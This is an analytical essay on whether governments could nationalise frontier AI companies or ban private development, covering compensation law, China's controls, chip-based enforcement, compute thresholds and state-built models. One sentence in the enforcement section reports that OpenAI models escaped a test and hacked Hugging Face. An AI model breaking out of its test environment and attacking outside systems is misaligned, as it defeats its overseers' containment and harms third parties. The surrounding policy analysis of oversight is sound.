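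The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team monitoring safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline without having passed an audit.

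The table shows how each measure affected ownership of the companies and their freedom to build and release models.

| Measure | Ownership | Permission to build | Permission to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not passed) | Officials would study nationalisation among other options | Kept, but developers would have to join a testing programme | Only for developers that took part |
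| Pentagon designation | No change | No change | No change for the public; Claude excluded from Pentagon work |
| June executive order | No change | No change | No permission needed; early government access is voluntary |
| Fable 5 directive | No change | No ban on training, but foreign staff lost access to two models | Withdrawn from foreigners by order, and from everyone in practice, for 18 days |
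| White House Accord | No change | No permission needed; voluntary safety controls | No permission needed; voluntary audits |

The Cairo Review concluded in June that soft nationalisation was already under way. It predicted that developers would stay privately owned but become more like defence contractors, with classified work, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. It also predicted that control would grow more through improvised responses to emergencies than through legislation. The Fable 5 directive fits that prediction well. The Accord is weaker evidence because it relies on the companies' own promises and gives the government no new legal power over them.

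### Proposals for public ownership

Several politicians and writers want the government to own part or all of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent public stake. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, and with the support of a few other shareholders it could choose the board. The public would also own half of any future profits.

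In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in government stakes in leading AI developers. His administration took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it gained little control because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A large stake with few voting rights could give the government a share of AI profits without making AI any safer.

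The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a narrower case for nationalising AI firms that fail. A bankrupt company's computers and models might be cheap, and the public would get something in return for a rescue. The government did much the same with General Motors in 2009, when it acquired about 60 per cent of the reorganised carmaker. It sold its last shares in 2013. But this approach would do little to control the most dangerous models, because the company with the best model is unlikely to go bankrupt.

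Ackerman, whose argument about oligarchs appeared in October 2026, goes further and favours the state taking the companies without paying for them.

The Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, oppose government control of this kind. When the US government bought a stake in Intel, Scott Lincicome of Cato objected that politics would start to influence the company's commercial decisions. CEI and R Street see government control as a threat to innovation, and less innovation in AI could mean losing ground to China.

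The earlier cases support part of this argument. A government that owned half of OpenAI might be tempted to hold back Anthropic, as the British Post Office held back the telephone. The argument about innovation is less certain, since the Atomic Energy Commission was good at developing weapons and submarine engines. Some people who favour government control would also welcome slower progress.

The Pentagon dispute suggests another objection to full public ownership. Anthropic was able to refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because the government did not own the company. If it had, only officials, courts and individual employees could have refused.

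### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the American Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally interpret this as the market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Ackerman's confiscation would therefore almost certainly be unconstitutional. The president also needs legal authority to seize a company. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

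Anthropic's market value gives an idea of the cost. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that they ended the first day 17 per cent higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. By 4 December, according to Fortune, the shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

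Buying Anthropic alone would cost about 30 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the American government spends each year. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 per cent, it would owe nearly $100 billion a year in interest. As with the British telegraph purchase, the deal would pay for itself only if the company's profits exceeded the interest.

A 50 per cent stake would cost $1.1 trillion, and the 5 per cent that Altman reportedly suggested would cost about $110 billion. The government could avoid paying cash by making the company issue new shares to it, but existing shareholders would bear the cost. Anthropic would have to double its number of shares to give the government half of the company, so each existing share would represent half as much of the business. Supporters might call this a tax, which doesn't require compensation, but shareholders would argue in court that it was a taking,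 which does.

The valuation date would also matter. Within a week of the sale, Anthropic's shares had fallen below $83, which valued the company at less than $1.5 trillion. Valuing the company then instead of on 4 December would save the government almost $700 billion. Courts try to disregard changes in value caused by the government's own plans, so officials could not simply threaten to ban the company's business and then buy it at the lower price.

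### Buying the companies or banning their competitors

Nationalisation alone would leave new companies free to compete, as would all the American measures of 2025 and 2026. But a government that had just spent $2.2 trillion on nationalisation would have a strong reason to forbid competition, as Parliament did after buying the telegraphs.

A ban without a takeover might cost the government much less. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer's building had lost about three-quarters of its value when Kansas prohibited making beer. The Supreme Court decided that the state owed him nothing, because it was preventing a harm to the public and had not taken the brewery for its own use. Later courts have required compensation when a regulation goes too far, which they usually decide case by case.

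A ban on frontier AI that also applied to the government would resemble the Kansas law. Banning private development while building a state version would be harder to defend without compensating the companies, particularly if the government stopped Anthropic from using its own models and then used them itself. Congress had few private owners to compensate when it reserved atomic energy for the state in 1946, but a similar law for AI would affect some of the most valuable companies in the world.

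### How China steers its private laboratories

The Chinese government has much more power over private companies than the American government does, but private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still build many of China's leading models.

China's compulsory checks are stricter than the voluntary American ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to register most generative AI services with the internet regulator and assess their security before offering them to the Chinese public. The assessments cover political content as well as safety. The rules do not apply to internal research, so a company generally needs permission to release a model to the public but not to train one.

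The government can also influence a company by reviewing its cybersecurity, buying its products, or deciding who gets scarce computing power. Sometimes it takes a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of its three board seats, although a stake that small would ordinarily give a shareholder almost no influence.

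The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and expects the Chinese government to build more of the infrastructure that private laboratories use. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is urging them to invest in computing centres and share open-source software. The latest five-year plan also covers leasing computing power and testing models. A company that relies on the state for computers and customers can remain private and still follow official priorities.

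This influence is one reason Beijing has not created a single state developer. It can usually get cooperation without taking over a company, and a takeover could damage what makes the company useful. Chinese laboratories compete intensely and need to attract engineers who could work elsewhere. Official policy documents on AI discuss pay, access to computing power, and making it easier for researchers to move between companies and institutes, which suggests the government is worried about losing talent.

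The Chinese government also wants businesses throughout the economy to use AI, a policy it calls "AI Plus". Many competing suppliers suit that aim better than one secret weapons programme would. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy, and the government had earlier let private payment apps compete with the digital yuan.

Public documents are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis. The Cairo Review suggests they might impose harsher controls if an important laboratory resisted instructions, a model caused a serious disaster, war threatened over Taiwan, or the United States made a dangerous breakthrough. Even then, it suggests, stricter licensing and compulsory government access would probably come before any seizure of a company.

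Each government may mistake the other's controls for a military programme. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington would not let a company's principles limit national security. Some American analysts regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. But The Cairo Review found no evidence that these laboratories were deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA.

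The Fable 5 directive may also have given foreign customers a reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off. Many American companies were using Chinese models by November 2026, but a congressional report that month attributed this to the models' quality, low cost and ease of customisation.

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control", which would not require either government to own an AI laboratory.

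## Whether a ban on private frontier AI could be enforced

When the American government forced Fable 5 off the market, it had to deal with only one company, which complied within hours. To enforce a ban on private frontier AI, a government would also have to stop developers who refused to cooperate, worked in secret or moved abroad. Its best means of doing so is its control over chips, which will work only as long as developers need a great many of them.

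### Few suppliers and very large sites

Very few companies can make the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia designs most of those sold outside China. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced chips, printing them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. With these companies' help, a government could learn roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them. The American government controlled uranium in a similar way after 1946, but it started before any private company owned reactor fuel. Companies already own millions of AI chips.

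The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for compute controls on the grounds that frontier training requires computing power, which outsiders can detect. Data and algorithms are much easier to hide.

The largest AI data centers are hard to miss. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and sometimes estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. A government should do better because it can also demand electricity and customs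 records.

Ownership is concentrated too. The five largest sites under construction or expansion are for Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, and SpaceX. Most other developers rent computers from cloud companies, so an order to a few of those companies would reach many developers.

A frontier training run can fit in a site smaller than the largest data centres. Suppose a developer uses Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers treat as a standard unit, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. A run of 10^26 operations lasting 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which would cost around $900 million and draw about 40 megawatts. Epoch AI mostly looks for sites that will reach 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. An electricity company would notice a 40-megawatt customer, but many ordinary data centres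 use that much, so inspectors would have to go inside to tell whether a site was being used for frontier training.

### What inspectors would measure

A ban needs a legal line between frontier training and everything else, and the usual choice is a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training. California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both use 10^26.

Officials can estimate the number of operations used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. They can also estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. A model that uses all of its 500 billion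 weights and learns from 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations, which is just under the limit. If the company's chip records implied 3 × 10^26, officials would have reason to ask the company to explain the difference.

Inspectors would have to confirm that a company had used its chips as declared, had not also used them for another large project, and had no more chips elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could later reduce the number of inspections. To find undeclared chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers.

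Most of this equipment does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that governments that do not trust each other could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A government policing only its own companies has an easier job, because it can search their premises and prosecute people who falsify records.

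Counting operations may not be enough, however. Chips also run finished models, and this use overlaps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts, so much of the computing goes into running the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that inspectors would need to know more than the total operations used in training or how computing is divided between training and use. Legislators would also have to decide whether a company that improves a downloaded model must count the operations the original developer used. If not, a company could stay below the threshold by starting from someone else's model.

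### Better methods weaken a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The table compares this with the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and gives the number of H100 chips that could do the work in 100 days.

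| Years from now | Operations, sixfold gain | Chips | Operations, threefold gain | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. A cluster of that size could repeat today's run after a little over four years at the faster rate and almost seven at the slower one. This is a crude extrapolation, since some improvements help only in large training runs and nobody knows how far the trend can continue. But if a government never lowered its threshold, the run would become lawful well before then, as soon as it needed fewer operations than the threshold.

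A threshold of 10^26 may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used less than this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A ban at that level would have left Anthropic free to train most of its 2026 models. But a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, thought the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

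Lowering the threshold would cover more models but also more developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. That is one twenty-fifth of 10^26, so a ban that covered such models would have to apply to far smaller companies than today's leading developers.

A ban could also use a measure other than computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan considers limits based on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested such limits on 22 November. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, but not gains from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic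 would combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do. Those tests make sense for deciding whether to release a model, but a ban on training has to apply before there is a model to test.

A ban might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a government cut research computing to a tenth and the same researchers kept working, progress would fall to 10^−0.45, or about 35 per cent of its former pace. If the yearly rate of improvement slowed by the same proportion, a sixfold gain would become 6^0.35, or about 1.9-fold, and the unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need nearly twelve years instead of four. The exponents are assumed, not measured, but they give a reason to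 limit computing for research as well as for training.

This benefit would be smaller under a ban-and-build strategy than under a general halt, because the state's researchers would keep improving their methods, and illegal training would become cheaper if those methods were stolen or leaked.

### Downloaded models, smuggled chips and foreign developers

A limit on new training does not affect models that people already have. A November 2026 congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models gave Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report warned that removing the models later would take years. It recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which is much narrower than a general ban.

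Forbidding American companies to develop frontier AI would probably make free Chinese models more popular, unless the state sold a good substitute. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace and kept publishing their models' weights, their free models would overtake the last ones American companies built before the ban in well under a year.

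Smuggling shows how hard it is to control chips after their first sale. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Their middle estimate was 140,000. If those had all been H100s, a single developer with all of them could have completed almost five training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days. Nvidia had long played the problem down, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News.

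Chips smuggled into China go to buyers whose own government does not object, but an American developer defying a domestic ban would also have to hide its chips from the local police. Bitcoin miners in China managed to hide their machines, but frontier training is much harder to split among small sites.

Export controls have left China short of computing power without stopping its developers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that one of Huawei's main sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Huawei designs its own chips, and if Chinese factories learn to make good ones in large numbers, Nvidia and TSMC will no longer be a chokepoint for the whole world.

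Developers could also leave the country. Researchers can move within weeks, but they would need chips, a lot of electricity and a government willing to host them. A frontier data centre can be built in as little as four months, though Finke reports that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site is twelve months. The American government could block the export of chips, whereas China could not effectively stop its Bitcoin miners from taking their machines abroad. It would have less influence over researchers who joined an established company in China, or over an allied country that disagreed with the ban.

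### Training, running and publishing

How well a ban could work depends on which activity it forbids.

| Banned activity | What officials could control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Chip sales, large data centres and known developers | Enforceable at home for some years, with inspections and a falling threshold |
| Running an existing model | Services that companies host, but not copies people have downloaded | Enforceable for secret models and large services, but not for private use of open-weight models |
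| Publishing research | Companies and laboratories that want to obey the law | Hard to enforce, and open to challenge in American courts |

Training is the easiest of these to stop because it takes many chips in constant use for weeks or months, and the companies able to do it are well known. Stopping training would also let a government act before a dangerous model exists. If it banned only sales to the public, companies could still build and test such models. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not apply to the incident.

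A ban on running models would work against a company that keeps its weights secret, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. But many large open-weight models can run on a single server with about eight chips, which looks like any other server from outside. Officials could still prevent someone from offering such a model to millions of customers, because that takes a data centre. The ban would therefore limit commercial use of AI far more than use by a few criminals.

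Research needs even less equipment. Scher and colleagues propose banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes inspections less reliable, and detecting it through interviews and whistleblowers. This could deter large companies, whose employees might report them, but would be much less effective against someone working alone. A ban could also face legal challenges in the United States, where courts have treated source code as speech. Leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so a ban that covered only publication would mostly affect universities and the developers of open models.

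### Is control of chips enough?

The most detailed case for relying on chips is Plan A, from a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Semafor reports that it calls for the United States and China to temporarily pause frontier research together. In the group's scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast.

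Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that either Washington or Beijing could use to stop them. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's argument that this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

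*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives the share of chips under monitoring as 98.5 per cent, which would leave 15,000 untracked in every million. The world already has several million H100s' worth of AI chips, so the untracked ones could in theory supply a training run of 10^26 operations. But someone would have to gather about 29,000 of them without attracting attention, which is much harder than owning a few.

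Plan A could succeed without catching every secret project. Its supporters expect monitored projects to keep improving, so a secret project using smuggled chips would fall further behind. They assume people won't be able to assemble dangerous amounts of untrackable computing power for about ten years.

Kaplan's disclosure made some readers doubt that figure. The next day, backslashN argued that if frontier models need so little computing, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, or may be already. Another commenter expected secret projects to be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause would be shorter. A third replied that the answer depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. That commenter guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since might reduce this to 10^26, which would still be a large project. All three were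 anonymous or little-known forum users working from a few published sentences. But Anthropic had said that outside estimates of its training compute were usually too high, so better-known forecasters may have overestimated it too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls on chips and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic is one of the companies that a ban would stop from developing frontier AI, though Amodei is also asking for laws that would slow it down.

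Even people who want a long halt mostly expect chip controls only to delay frontier AI development. Their estimates of how long the delay would last depend more on which countries take part than on inspection technology.

| Who stops | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | About six months, until a Chinese company catches up | Scher and colleagues |
| The United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
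| The United States and China first, then every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply | Ten years | AI Futures Project's scenario |

The six-month estimate is the most relevant to a purely American ban, but it assumes that nobody in the United States keeps building frontier AI. If a state project continued at the same speed, the country could keep its lead while the ban removed the project's private competitors.

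What enforcement must achieve depends on the danger the government wants to prevent. If the state's AI can protect people from weaker systems, the ban has to keep private developers behind the state, and chip controls could do that for as long as computing power gives a large advantage. If an AI of a certain ability could help someone make a devastating biological weapon regardless of what the state has built, the state's lead would offer little protection. The ban would then work only until developers could train an AI with that ability on hardware that inspectors do not monitor.

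The ban might end sooner for political reasons. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project would grow the longer the pause lasted. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers the breakdown of an agreement a bigger danger than secret projects. A domestic ban has the same weakness, because a new government could repeal it even if inspectors could find every large cluster in the country. In Ecuador, a new government repealed a ban on private electronic money after three years.

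## AI models that governments have built

A ban on private frontier AI would leave the public with whatever the state could build, so the strategy depends on the quality of the state's models as much as on enforcement. Several governments already pay for AI models or AI research while private firms remain free to compete. None of these governments had released a model near the frontier by December 2026. The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos suggests that even American intelligence agencies had nothing better of their own, though a secret model could exist.

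### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They published the training code and data sources as well as the weights, so other researchers can reproduce the model. Most developers of open-weight models publish little about their data.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. They excluded websites whose owners had blocked AI companies' crawlers, including pages copied before the owners objected. To stop the models from reciting their sources word for word, the team used a training method that ignored some of the tokens in each passage. This prevented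 verbatim recitation even of text that appeared 128 times in training.

Training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token (6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens). The team used up to 4,096 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. Renting similar chips commercially for the same work would probably cost between $10 million and $20 million, not counting salaries, experiments or the smaller model.

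Apertus was among the best fully open models for multilingual work, but it was far from the frontier. Heise's *Apertus tested* noted that the builders' own report indicated this. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the larger Apertus model was well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses and likes Apertus, estimated that at launch it was about two years behind the best American models.

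Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can interpret images and reasons better than the earlier version. The Swiss software agency Liip compared both versions with OpenAI models in an assistant that answers questions about Zurich, where Liip is based. "Match rate +1" is one of Liip's quality scores, and faithfulness measures how far the sources support each part of an answer.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Answers scored | Match rate +1 | Faithfulness |
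|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | January to June | 1,466 | 40% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | January to June | 3,935 | 70% | 0.83 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 25 July to 14 August | 287 | 59% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31 July to 14 August | 216 | 87% | 0.84 |

Apertus and its competitor both improved a lot. The gap in match rate shrank from 30 points to 27, but the second period had so few answers that the margin of error on that change is about eight points either way. Apertus 1.5 also scored below GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to Apertus because the answers also depend on the software that finds relevant documents, which Liip's head of AI projects thinks still needs adjusting to suit Apertus.

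A shortage of computing power for the final training run cannot explain the whole gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which came close to the best American models in January 2025, used roughly a third less computing power than Apertus. DeepSeek had a more efficient design, had done more reinforcement learning, and did not follow the Swiss rules about data. The head of a Singaporean team that adapted Apertus told Ibrahim that full openness limits the usable data and so reduces performance.

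Apertus also has few users to learn from. In September 2026 its developers arranged to get voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the private Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

Apertus's developers meant it as a base for others to adapt, not a rival to ChatGPT, and by that standard it has done reasonably well. By September 2026, people had downloaded it more than four million times, and the developers knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, some too sensitive to send to a foreign company. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* also lists 16 small models released in June, and version 2.0 is due in 2027.

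In September 2023, a research institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government came somewhat closer to the frontier when it released Falcon 180B. The model briefly led a popular ranking of open-weight models but was weaker than GPT-4.

### The Genesis Mission

The White House launched the Genesis Mission, the US government's largest civilian AI programme, in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), not to build a general frontier model. The department describes it in *The Genesis Mission* (2025) as a scientific platform.

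Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026, an average of about $18 million each, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the number of projects at 297 by October. Some of the money may have come from other scientific research, though Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

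Private companies supply much of the AI for the Genesis Mission. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic joined only seven months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Credits cost the companies less than their list price and may win them future customers, so the gift is probably smaller than it looks. A ban on private development would cut the mission off from these companies' future models unless the state could replace them.

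### Europe's plans for a frontier model

The European Union's most advanced plan for a frontier model also relies on a company. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing organisation, invited proposals for a model with at least 400 billion weights. In June the Commission announced that it had chosen a group led by Domyn, an Italian company (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model will cover all 24 official EU languages, and anyone will be able to download it.

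Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that the prize lets the consortium use up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips similar to the H100. If all of EuroHPC's machines together matched 40,000 H100s, the consortium would have the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. In a year, these could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is about twice what Apertus used and an eighth of 10^26.

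A model that used all 400 billion weights for every token would need 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on as much text as Apertus did, nearly three times that allowance. The developers plan a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token and so needs much less computation. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how capable the model will be.

A second European project is at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private pledges at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on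 AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

### Public budgets and company budgets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026, which Fortune collected in October, total as much as $740 billion. The table shows how long the four companies took in 2025 to spend the cost of each public programme, at $1.15 to the euro.

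| Programme | Amount | Time the four companies took to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE, an EU network for AI in science | €107 million | Under 3 hours |
| European Future AI Initiative, initial funding | Over €1 billion | About a day |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | Over $5 billion | 4 to 5 days |
| EU AI factories (supercomputers for AI) | €10 billion | About 10 days |

The RAISE figure comes from CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. Science Business reported in February 2025 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the €10 billion for AI factories "the largest public investment in AI in the world".

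The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. The companies' investment includes Amazon's warehouses, as well as data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and most of it does not pay for training frontier models. But the public programmes also spread their money over several years and many purposes. The EU also has a €200 billion investment plan, but much of that must come from private sources. Communications of the ACM asked the business group that had pledged €150 billion for an interview and got no details.

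A government that made AI a priority could spend far more. The $410 billion is about 6 per cent of what the American government spends in a year. The small budgets are a political choice, so they do not show what a state could do if it tried as hard as the companies.

### Pay, procurement and speed

Governments may find it harder to raise salaries than budgets. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. Most American civil servants' salaries are capped at about $200,000. CFG, a Brussels think tank, says a European frontier laboratory would need to offer competitive salaries. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training will require a billion-dollar budget from 2027. The private pledges to the European Future AI Initiative total €160 million a year.

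Some good researchers will work for less than AI companies pay. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not build them, recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind while advertising salaries of up to about £145,000. A state can also avoid civil service pay scales by having contractors employ the staff, as the US Department of Energy does at nearly all of its national laboratories.

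Procurement has been slow where governments wanted new buildings. The European Commission announced a plan for "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres for AI, in February 2025. The EU adopted the necessary regulation in early 2026 and invited bids about six months later, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). In the 17 months between the announcement and the invitation for bids, the fastest private builder could have finished four frontier data centres one after another. Each gigafactory would cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed and that the chips would be American.

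Governments moved faster when they already owned the computers. The Commission took only four months to choose Domyn's consortium, and Switzerland trained Apertus on a machine it had already bought.

### What an exclusive project would inherit

Supporters of a state monopoly can reply that none of these programmes resembles what they want. Apertus began with a university team and a share of a national supercomputer, whereas an American project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted would begin with the leading companies' researchers, chips, code and model weights. It would therefore start at the frontier, and it would receive the user feedback that is now divided among several companies. State provision can also work well when the state has the right partners, as Brazil did when it worked with banks on Pix.

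This is a good reply about the starting point, but frontier models become outdated within months, so the project would lose its inherited lead unless it kept improving its models. The existing programmes are more informative about that later stage, when officials would set salaries, approve purchases and decide which data researchers could use.

Competition between American developers would also end. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that central planners can manage predictable improvements but do badly when nobody knows which approach will work. He contrasts the Soviet Union's planned electronics city, Zelenograd, with Silicon Valley, where many firms could try different ideas. The Soviet Union differed from California in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of central control. Still, AI methods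 improve so fast that a project pursuing only one approach could quickly fall behind foreign rivals.

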